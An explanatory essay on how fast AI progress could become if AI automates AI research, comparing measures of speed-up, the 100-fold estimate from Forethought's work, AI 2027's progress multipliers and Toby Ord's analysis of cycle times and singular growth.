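# How fast AI progress could become, and whether its speed can be bounded in advance

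## What it means for AI progress to be 10 or 100 times faster

Can anyone say today that AI progress will never exceed some speed, such as 10 or 100 times its pace in recent years? The question matters because AI companies now use their AI systems to help build the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that AI is taking over a growing share of this work there. If better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI, progress could become much faster than anyone has seen. Governments and companies would prepare differently for a tenfold speed-up than for a hundredfold one, and if they had a reliable upper limit, they would know the worst case to plan for.

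Several things might limit how fast AI progress can become. It takes time to train and test a new system, chips and human attention are scarce, and software and hardware cannot improve forever. Judging any of these limits requires being clear about what "10 times faster" means. Researchers use the phrase for at least four different quantities, and progress that is 10 times faster by one measure can be 5 or 100 times faster by another.

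### Good's argument and the three feedback loops

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could do it better than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

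Good's argument requires the design work to repeat, a step he left implicit and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better at AI research than the one before. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Good's argument gives a reason to expect this feedback loop but doesn't determine its speed. His premises would still be true even if each improvement were smaller than the last or each round took years.

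Good also imagined a machine that already surpasses people at everything. AI systems started helping to improve AI well before reaching that level, by doing only part of the research. In 2022, an AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and language models now write code for their successors. Researchers therefore use "intelligence explosion" more broadly, for any rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI systems helping to build better ones.

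*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up AI progress. They differ in what the AI improves and whose jobs it would have to do.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, and ways of getting more out of a trained model | Researchers and engineers at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months |
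| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Research staff at chip firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips: many months |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Everyone who builds, supplies and runs chip factories, from miners to machine operators | Building new factories: years |

The software loop will probably close first. All the work happens on computers, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it and generate the data they need to automate it. Chip research also happens largely on computers, but specialists hold much of the knowledge and pass it on to apprentices, and some experiments need physical equipment. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than the rest of AI.

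The effects of the loops can also combine. If software improvements alone are too weak to keep progress accelerating, adding AI that designs better chips might be enough, or, later, adding robots that build chip factories. Most of the debate about extreme speeds still concerns the software loop, because it has the shortest delays and can run on chips that companies already own.

### Effective compute and the baseline of 10 times a year

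Researchers need a way to measure AI progress before they can say how fast it is. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so most use effective compute. "Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and effective compute multiplies that number by how efficiently the software uses them.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses a made-up example to show how to calculate growth in effective compute. An AI company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 operations and improved algorithms. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. The new algorithms needed roughly a third of that, so software became about three times as efficient. Training compute also grew threefold. Together, these gains raised effective compute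 tenfold in one year, from 10^25 to 10^26.

METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, adds to this definition that the team with the old algorithms gets about three months to adapt them to the larger amount of compute. Without that time, the comparison would underrate the old algorithms, because nobody had tuned them to run at that scale.

This measure works poorly when an algorithm helps more at large scale than at small scale, because there is then no single efficiency gain to report. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Measurements of software progress made while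 compute is growing quickly will therefore include some gains that the software would not have delivered on a fixed stock of chips.

The usual baseline is that effective compute grows tenfold every year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* used this rate in March 2025 and credited it to Epoch AI. A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so at this rate effective compute doubles about every 110 days.

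"Ten times faster" then means that each doubling takes a tenth of the time, or 11 days. Ten years of growth would fit into one year, so effective compute, which used to grow 10-fold in a year, would grow ten-billion-fold (10 multiplied by itself ten times) rather than 100-fold. At 100 times the baseline, it would double every 26 hours. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, a language model that could barely stay coherent for a few paragraphs, to ChatGPT. An advance of that size would take 16 weeks at 10 times the recent pace and 11 days at 100 times.

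That baseline is more than a year and a half old, and newer estimates mostly support a higher one. The change is small for training compute. Epoch AI used to recommend a growth figure of 4 to 5 times a year, and its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth at 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020.

Estimates of the software half of AI progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three older estimates, all between roughly 3 and 4 times a year. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho adds that his guess might change from day to day, which seems fair given how weak the evidence is.

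Two other results are at the extremes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But the experiment stopped at 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what leading models use, and it left out the later stages of training, where companies have recently made large gains. At the other end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a bigger one, so the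 60-fold figure probably overstates progress at the frontier.

Here is what each estimate would imply if training compute grows fivefold a year:

| Software gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (Patel and Han) | 9.4× | 113 days |
| 3× (low end of the older estimates) | 15× | 93 days |
| 10× (Ho) | 50× | 65 days |
| 60× (MIRI) | 300× | 44 days |

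The old baseline is near the slow end of the table. Even the fivefold figure for compute may not fit every company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most recent gains in capability have come from better algorithms, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models use.

Tenfold growth in effective compute per year remains the convenient baseline, because the best-known estimates of future speed are multiples of it. A different baseline would change those multiples. If effective compute doubled every day, for example, progress would be 110 times as fast as the tenfold baseline, but 65 times as fast as the rate that Ho's and Epoch AI's newer figures imply.

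The period that counts as "recent" matters just as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Ten times the pace before that date is therefore only about five times the pace after it. METR's definition uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the baseline in Anthropic's safety policy as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Two people who agree on the current pace of progress could give speed-ups that differ by a factor of two because they compare it with different years.

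### Four quantities that all get called "10x"

The examples so far use the speed-up over the recent pace, which is the rate of AI progress at some future time divided by the rate in recent years. This is the natural quantity for judging how much the world will have to absorb in a given year, but many published numbers measure something else.

Some count only the speed of software progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought, simulates what happens after AI systems take over all the research at an AI company while its stock of chips stays the same. The simulation assumes that software supplied half of recent progress and growing compute the other half. Without more chips, all progress must come from software, so three years' worth of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

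The same conversion applies to speeds. If software improves 10 times as fast and the chips are frozen, AI as a whole progresses 5 times as fast. If the company's compute keeps growing at its old rate, that adds another 0.5, for a total of 5.5 times. The factor of two depends on the assumption that software accounts for half of progress. With Ho's estimate for software and Epoch AI's for compute, software would account for about 59% of recent progress, and three years of total progress would take five years of software progress rather than six.

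(The paper's own units do not quite match up. Its simulation starts from a software doubling time of three months, which is 16-fold growth a year from software alone, although it elsewhere puts the growth of effective compute from all sources at 10-fold. Its results are easier to trust as "years of progress" than as orders of magnitude.)

A third quantity is labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers get their own work done because of AI, and it is usually much larger than the effect on progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tracks a narrow version, the speed-up AI gives software engineers at AI companies. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding 10 times as fast and changes nothing else, a week's work takes 55% of a week, and the uplift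 is 1.8. Even if the coding took no time at all, the uplift would be only 2. In discussing how much code a company produces, Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, similarly argues that faster coding can raise total output only up to a fixed limit if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. A company can partly get around this by shifting people's time towards the tasks that AI has sped up, but the extra code is probably worth less than the old code was.

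Making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. The Forethought simulation replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The paper's median estimate is that software progress then becomes 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. With chips held fixed, AI progress as a whole becomes only 4 times as fast. Someone could therefore accurately call this a 900-fold, 8-fold or 4-fold acceleration, depending on whether they were measuring research labour, software progress or overall AI progress.

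The paper also draws on a survey that asked five AI researchers how much this same kind of automation would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which the paper converts to a tenfold speed-up of software progress. When the researchers estimated each source of acceleration separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the geometric mean was 14, or 28 for software. Five people is a very small sample, and it is a little worrying that changing the question nearly tripled the answer.

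The last of the four is the progress multiplier, which causes the most confusion at high speeds. It is the speed of progress with AI help divided by the speed humans would manage without it *at that same moment*. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the technical supplement to a scenario of rapid AI development, uses it for algorithmic progress.

The multiplier and the speed-up over the past pace are currently fairly close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic without AI help would progress at about 1.2 times its old rate, because it also has more staff and chips than it used to. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a multiplier of about 1.7.

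Later, the multiplier can instead exceed the speed-up, because the easy ideas run out and unaided humans would find progress harder. If AI progresses at 10 times its recent pace when humans alone would manage only a tenth of that pace, the speed-up is 10 and the multiplier is 100. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites a multiplier of 417 from AI 2027's analysis, for AI that outclasses the best human researchers. This number compares progress with what humans alone would achieve at that stage. It is not a forecast that a year will bring 417 years' worth of progress at the old rate.

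The table applies all four to the case of 900-fold research labour. The last row also assumes, only for illustration, that humans alone would by then improve software at half the rate of 2020 to 2024.

| What someone might report | Size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 900× | The human staff before automation |
| Speed of software progress | 8× | Software progress in 2020–2024 |
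| Speed of all AI progress, chips frozen | 4× | All AI progress in 2020–2024 |
| Progress multiplier for software | 16× | What humans alone would achieve at that moment |

### Peak speed, average speed, and bounds as opposed to forecasts

A claim about the speed of AI progress should also include how long that speed lasts. Suppose that AI progresses at 100 times its recent pace for ten days and at its recent pace for the rest of the year. Its average speed over the year is then only 3.7 times the recent pace, though the peak is 100 times. We need the average to estimate how much more capable AI will be at the end of the year, and the peak to estimate how much could change before a safety team finishes a single evaluation.

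Published estimates average over different periods, often without emphasizing which. METR defines a speed-up as a two-year stretch in which a year's worth of progress happens every four months. That is an average of 3 times over two years, and it doesn't specify the speed in the fastest month. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* averages over one year in its headline results. It concludes that AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast, could potentially be more than 10 times as fast, and will not be 30 times as fast unless AI research changes in some fundamental way.

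That last claim concerns the average speed over a full year, and progress could be faster over a few months. The same simulation gives a chance of about 10% that ten years of progress happen within four months, which is an average of at least 30 times the baseline rate. Both results can hold because the total remaining progress is limited. The paper assumes that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, which amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at the baseline rate. If only 16 years of progress remain, 30 years of progress can't happen in one year, however fast the work goes, but 10 might happen in a few months.

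A forecast of how fast AI will progress is also different from an upper bound, which is a speed that progress cannot exceed. Someone can expect moderate progress without being able to rule out extreme progress. Ho, for example, leans towards the view that shortages of computing power will prevent a runaway acceleration in software, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year, which is about five times the pace he estimates for today.

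A forecast's range, however wide, is not an upper bound. The Forethought simulation never draws an initial software speed-up above 32 because its builders chose 32 as the top of the range, based on surveys and a simple economic model. They describe the simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. An upper bound must hold for every method of improving AI, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

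Examples of fast processes in software or nature are popular evidence, but they can only show that a certain speed is possible, not that a higher one is impossible. The estimate that AI progress might reach 100 times its recent pace relies on such examples, so they can't show that 100 times is the limit. Establishing a bound would require identifying a step that every way of improving AI depends on, and showing how fast that step can be done.

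Even a sound bound on effective compute might not limit how fast AI capabilities improve, which is what people care about. The simulation assumes that each doubling of effective compute improves AI by as much as it has in recent years. If a new approach made each doubling worth more, capabilities could improve much faster while effective compute stayed within the bound. A bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. At a million times the recent pace, effective compute would double about every ten seconds. Progress will very probably never be that fast, but knowing this for certain would not help a government decide what to prepare for.

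## The estimate that AI progress could reach 100 times its recent pace

The figure of 100 times comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. The body of the paper gives it as the theoretical limit on the speed of AI progress. The reasoning takes up about a page in an appendix, where the authors more tentatively find it conceivable that AI progress could become 100 times as fast as in recent years, "or faster". They are considering what might be possible in principle, not predicting that it will happen.

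### From 150 weeks to ten days

Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain has taken three years, or roughly 150 weeks. If effective compute doubled every day, a thousandfold gain would take ten days, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Ten days is about 1.5 weeks, so progress would be about 100 times as fast.

Rounding has little effect on the estimate. Three years is about 110 times as long as ten days, not 100 times. But the baseline of tenfold growth a year is also rounded down from 12.6, the product of 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute and a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At 12.6-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles about every 100 days, so one doubling a day is about 100 times as fast.

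The claim therefore amounts to a doubling time of one day. The authors picked that doubling time first and then looked for signs that it is possible, rather than deriving it from a measurement of how fast AI could improve.

### What the authors offer in support

For the first of the three feedback loops, software, they point to post-training enhancements, which get more out of an already trained model through methods such as better prompts or fine-tuning on new data. A company can implement and test some of these within a day. Epoch AI estimated that a selection of them was worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute.

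A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings and a thirtyfold gain is 4.9. An AI company that found one such enhancement every two to five days would therefore sustain one doubling a day. Two to four of them would produce a thousandfold gain, provided their effects multiplied.

That makes a short burst of daily doublings easier to imagine, but being able to test an idea within a day doesn't mean having a good one every few days. Epoch AI also selected its examples, and researchers did not discover them at anything like that rate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept that enhancements of this kind would eventually bring diminishing returns. Progress would then be limited by the time it takes to train a new model, which is currently months.

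They give no figure for chip technology. A better chip design doesn't help AI until factories have printed a useful number of the chips. They estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about 12 months, because NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about that often. They see no obvious reason why chip technology couldn't improve as fast as software if factories could eventually make chips in a day. But then the case for fast progress in chip technology depends entirely on the case for fast chip production.

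The evidence on how fast chip production could grow comes from fruit flies. A fly's brain computes, so a growing population of flies is a growing stock of computing power. At 29°C, a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. By what the authors call a naive count, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, which is 6.7 doublings, or one every 1.2 days. The count assumes that every egg survives and that the food never runs out.

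The main objection to this comparison, which the paper itself raises, is that a computer chip can run any program written for it, whereas nobody can load software into a fly. Flexible computing power may take longer to make. This seems a serious problem, because AI companies want chips in order to run their models on them. Flies also live on food that other organisms have made, while a chip industry has to refine its materials and build its own machines.

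On the other hand, evolution probably didn't find the fastest possible way to copy computing power. AI 2027 gives a reason to think that engineers could do better. Plants and insects have to reproduce as self-contained organisms, but an economy can divide the work among specialised factories that ship parts to one another. Fruit flies are therefore a weak guide, since chip factories might never come close to a fly's doubling time or might beat it.

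### Why 100 times is not a ceiling

A summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 17 March 2025. Two days later a commenter, OscarD, wrote that the 100-fold limit had at first looked like a bare assertion because its justification was in an appendix. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, replied in August that he thought the appendix gives an argument for a lower bound on the maximum speed, although the paper presents 100 times as an upper bound. He reasoned that if something can double in a day, the maximum is at least one doubling a day.

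The appendix's own numbers show that Kokotajlo is right. A single enhancement that increased effective compute thirtyfold and took one day to test would produce nearly five doublings in that day, almost 500 times the recent pace. The paper acknowledges that better enhancements could bring the doubling time below a day.

The loops can also run at the same time. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips. If each doubled once a day, effective compute would grow eightfold a day, which is 300 times the recent pace.

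The estimate also depends on the choice of organism. AI 2027 uses a biological comparison to discuss how fast a robot economy could grow, and notes that bacteria reproduce in hours. A doubling every two hours would be 1,200 times the recent pace. Bacteria have no brains, so they are a worse model of computing power than flies are. But a true upper limit shouldn't rise twelvefold because someone picks a smaller organism.

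Proving a ceiling would require knowing both the shortest time in which one round of improvement can take effect and the largest gain that one round can bring, whatever the method. Suppose we knew that no improvement can take effect in less than a day. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software and chips could improve effective compute by about 24 orders of magnitude, or 80 doublings, using the Earth's resources. Without a limit on the gain from one round, all 80 doublings could in principle come on the same day. The ceiling would then be 8,000 times the recent pace, and even that number would depend on a speculative estimate of how much improvement is still possible.

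The shortest possible generation time is still the natural place to look for a limit on the speed of AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a period of super-exponential progress would likely end when the generation time can't get any shorter. The examples of fruit flies and post-training enhancements don't establish what that minimum is for AI.

The appendix gives a reason not to dismiss the possibility that AI progress could become 100 times as fast, but that is much weaker than establishing a floor. A strict floor would need an example of general-purpose AI, or the chips that run it, doubling in a day again and again.

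The paper also notes that regulation and other human bottlenecks could slow progress, and that AI might approach physical limits before it reaches top speed. These points don't change what is possible in principle, but both could easily matter more than the theoretical maximum for predicting what will actually happen.

### The million-fold speed-up in AI 2027

OscarD's comment raised a second puzzle. It said that the "wildly superintelligent" AI in AI 2027 speeds up AI research by a factor of a million, which is 10,000 times the supposed theoretical limit. The number came from a draft, since the scenario was not published until 3 April 2025, and OscarD had already told its authors that the number seemed implausibly high. The table of estimates in the technical supplement they published that month goes up to 2,000.

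The meaning of a million-fold speed-up depends greatly on what it is measured against. If the baseline is the recent pace, effective compute would double about every ten seconds. It would grow a thousandfold in a minute and a half, and AI would use up the 80 doublings available on Earth in 13 minutes. It is hard to see how research could work at that speed, since even a small experiment takes longer than ten seconds.

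Kokotajlo replied that the number means something else, because AI 2027 uses the progress multiplier. He suggests imagining that AI systems are banned from helping with AI research in the middle of an intelligence explosion, so humans have to continue alone. If they would then make almost no progress, the multiplier could be huge.

A million-fold multiplier and a hundredfold speed-up would describe the same speed if humans working alone at that point would progress at one ten-thousandth of the recent pace, doubling effective compute every 3,000 years.

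The two measures are easy to confuse. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post about the scenario, gives a final multiplier of 2,500 and describes it as "a decade's worth of progress every day or so". It explains only in a footnote that this is relative to future progress without AI, not today's progress.

The estimates in the supplement to AI 2027 show how the measures drift apart. For each stage, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland estimated how long humans would need without AI help, and how long the stage would take with it. They assumed no growth in training compute. These are their median estimates:

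| Stage | Humans alone | Progress multiplier, from start to end of stage | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI that codes as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply, to AI that can do the same for all AI research | 4 years | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| From there to AI that is vastly better at AI research than the best human | 19 years | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| From there to AI that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

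The multiplier rises 400-fold over the three stages, yet the last stage still takes about half as long as the first. This comparison is rough because the stages are not equal steps, but most of the increase seems to offset the growing difficulty of the research.

The supplement's figures allow its highest multiplier to be converted into a speed-up. It assumes that AI's research ability improves by a fixed factor each time the total amount of research done doubles. When AI matches a typical researcher at a leading company, that total is about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 rate. Humans alone would then need 5 more years to build the superhuman researcher, and the 19 and 95 years in the table would bring the total to 129 years.

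A year of human work adds 10% to a stock of 10 years' work but less than 1% to a stock of 129 years' work. Unaided humans would therefore progress about 13 times more slowly at the end than at the start. Dividing the multiplier of 2,000 by 13 implies that software would progress about 155 times as fast as at the start. If software accounted for half of earlier progress and the stock of chips stays fixed, AI as a whole would progress just under 80 times as fast.

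That is surprisingly close to 100, given how differently the two groups reasoned. But the match is only weak evidence, because Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, and their 80% range for how long the last stage would take humans alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

### What they still disagree about

The published estimates hardly conflict once they are in the same units. In his reply, Kokotajlo objects to treating 100 times the recent pace as a limit, but he doesn't defend the idea that AI will progress a million times as fast as it does today. The appendix also allows for progress faster than 100 times the recent pace.

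The draft's million-fold figure is harder to reconcile. If unaided humans had slowed down only thirteenfold, as in the conversion above, a million-fold multiplier would still mean that software was improving about 77,000 times as fast as before. To bring that down to about 100, the draft would have to describe a much later stage, at which humans alone would be almost stuck. It may well be describing that stage, but neither Kokotajlo nor OscarD says so. The difference in definitions could explain the whole gap, but it doesn't necessarily.

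The two groups also base their numbers on different things, which could hide a real disagreement. The large multipliers in AI 2027 depend on how well AI can choose experiments and learn from them. AI 2027 expects computing power for experiments to be scarce, and concludes that a multiplier above about 25 requires better research judgement than any human has. Second Thoughts illustrates how gains might multiply to 2,500: AI chooses experiments that are 10 times as informative, learns 5 times as much from each, avoids the bugs that would have wasted half of the experiments, and needs only a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment.

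Such estimates are very uncertain even for much smaller multipliers. The supplement to AI 2027 used three methods to estimate the multiplier for AI that can do all the work of the best human researchers. Multiplying the separate sources of acceleration gave 417, the example of a large multiplier mentioned earlier, which the supplement rejected as too high. The other two methods, based partly on surveys, gave 26 and 24, and the supplement settled on 25.

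Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill instead reason from how quickly a single step can finish, such as a software test or the growth of a fly. Their examples leave open whether AI would have enough good ideas to make each step useful. The estimates in AI 2027 leave open how long each step would take. Better judgement lets researchers learn more from each experiment, but they may still have to wait for it to finish. The two approaches could still give very different answers, depending on how far AI could avoid that wait by running smaller experiments or predicting their results.

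## How the time each cycle takes limits the speed

An AI system that helps improve AI has to wait for training runs to finish, experiments to return results and factories to deliver chips. These waits are part of the generation time, which is how long one full cycle of AI improving AI takes. The most common mathematical models of an intelligence explosion can predict infinitely fast progress because they leave out the generation time.

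### How the standard model reaches infinity

Many of these models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures how capable the AI is, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so each doubling takes as long as the one before, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

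If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months. AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast but has twice as far to go to double again, so the second doubling takes three months and the third takes six weeks. The total time for any number of doublings stays below twelve months, so A passes every finite level within a year.

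The same thing happens at any r above 1, only later. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. In general, the time from a starting level A₀ to infinity is A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1)), which is finite whenever r is above 1.

(Researchers also use the letter r for the returns to research, meaning the doublings of software efficiency that each doubling of research input brings. The exponent is a different number. But when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, both numbers pass 1 at the same point.)

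The philosopher Toby Ord calls this pattern singular growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. The equation might describe part of an intelligence explosion well, then fail when a limit it leaves out takes effect. But we can't use it to predict how fast progress will be at that point, because it has no maximum speed.

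Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a concrete version of singular growth in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Solomonoff imagined that AI running on those computers took over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to 4 years.

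This pace becomes implausible shortly before the end, when the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth would take two minutes. In those two minutes, AI would have to design and manufacture a new generation of chips and start running on them. Faster thinking shortens the design work, but it doesn't make a factory run faster.

### Why singular growth needs ever shorter cycles

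Ord argues that the equation is inaccurate because it treats improvement as smooth, when it happens in steps. The feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises each time it arrives. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to be a good approximation, but one step of AI improving AI could take months or years, which would make it a poor one.

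Let Aₙ be the AI's capability after n cycles, and let f(Aₙ) be the amount that the next cycle adds:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every cycle takes the same time, A can't reach infinity by any date, because only finitely many cycles will have finished and each will have added a finite amount. Even if f(A) is A², which gives singular growth in the smooth model, each cycle only roughly squares A, which roughly doubles its number of digits.

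This growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, but it isn't singular. In the smooth model, only a narrow family of equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, produces such growth. When improvement comes in steps, strong feedback normally produces it. For example, if A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on, it grows about 310-fold in a year but remains finite at every later date.

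To reach infinity, AI has to complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must keep getting shorter. Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirement. If Tₙ is the time the nth cycle takes and ΔAₙ is what it adds, then

A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the ancient puzzle about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite journey. He calls the requirement on the gains the boundlessness condition, because A has to grow past every limit if the cycles go on forever. Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, since the cycle times add up to 4 years and capability doubles with each cycle.

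Shrinking isn't enough if it happens too slowly. If the cycles take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number of years. The gains, on the other hand, can be tiny. Ord compares a case that narrowly meets the Zeno condition with one that narrowly fails it:

| | Meets both conditions | Fails the Zeno condition |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the nth cycle | 1/n^1.01 years | 1/n years |
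| What the nth cycle does | Adds 1/n to A | Multiplies A by 2^A |
| A after four cycles, if it starts at 1 | About 3 | A number with 620 digits |
| When A reaches infinity | After about 100 years | Never |

Four cycles take just over two years in both columns. Over the next two years, the case that never reaches infinity is far more worrying. We can therefore infer very little about how fast growth is at any particular time from whether it is singular.

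A limited stretch of data also can't show whether growth is singular, because the theorem depends on what happens over infinitely many cycles. Measurements could show that each cycle so far was 10% shorter than the last, but not that this will continue.

### Why a shortest cycle does not cap the speed

Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If he is right, singular growth has to stop at some point. But a ceiling on speed also requires a limit on the gain per cycle, which could otherwise keep rising:

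maximum speed = most doublings per cycle ÷ shortest cycle time

At the baseline of tenfold growth a year, effective compute doubles every 110 days. If AI achieved a tenfold gain every 90 days, that would be 3.32 doublings per cycle, or one every 27 days, which is about 4 times the recent pace. One doubling every 7 days would be about 16 times the recent pace. Progress would be faster with the weekly cycle, despite its smaller gain, because the cycle would repeat 13 times as often.

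This table gives the speed-up over the recent pace for other combinations:

| Cycle time | Twofold gain per cycle | Tenfold gain per cycle | Thousandfold gain per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3× | 1× | 3× |
| 90 days | 1.2× | 4× | 12× |
| 7 days | 16× | 52× | 156× |
| 1 day | 110× | 365× | 1,095× |

Nobody has shown that the gain from one cycle is limited to a thousandfold. If every cycle took at least 90 days and could bring up to the 24 orders of magnitude of improvement that may be possible on Earth, progress over a full cycle could average at most 97 times the recent pace. But some ways of improving AI already take much less than 90 days.

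Burtsev reaches a similar limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). In his model, a gain in capability raises research productivity only after a delay, τ. A reproduction number, R, compares how strongly a gain feeds back into research with how quickly research is getting harder. When R is above 1, small gains amplify themselves, but at a rate no faster than ln(R)/τ, however much research the AI does. With Burtsev's assumed delay of half a year and an R of 2, an extra gain could double no faster than every six months.

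That limit applies to how fast an extra gain compounds, not to how fast AI improves overall. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from broad competence to far greater ability in 0.45 years, which is shorter than the half-year delay. Without any feedback, the same advance would take 72 years. He chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not as forecasts, but they show that a lot can happen within one cycle if research is already moving fast when the cycle begins.

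### Training runs and post-training

In software research, the training run seems to be the longest unavoidable wait in each cycle, and so to limit how short a cycle could become. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can currently take three months or more. Once a model is ready, a company can use it for research almost immediately. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, knows of no direct evidence on how much slow steps like training would hold back progress.

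A company can start one training run before another ends. If it began a three-month run every month, it would have a new model every month. Each model would still need three months of training before it could help build a successor, so the generation time would be no shorter.

Developers can avoid the wait by improving an existing model. Post-training enhancements can take only days, and Ord notes that AI can redesign a scaffold in seconds. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in several steps. He expects such fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes. A fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold might perform somewhat better, but its underlying abilities would stay the same.

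I think this is right about scaffolds, but post-training is a harder case.

 Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far repeated post-training could go.

The other way to reduce the wait is to make training faster. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that training each new generation could take months, which would slow progress. But better algorithms have steadily reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, and Eth and Davidson estimate that for language models it halves about every six months. At that rate, a training run that takes three months today would take six weeks half a year later on the same chips. They conclude that AI could repeatedly shorten training runs and experiments, so progress might keep accelerating.

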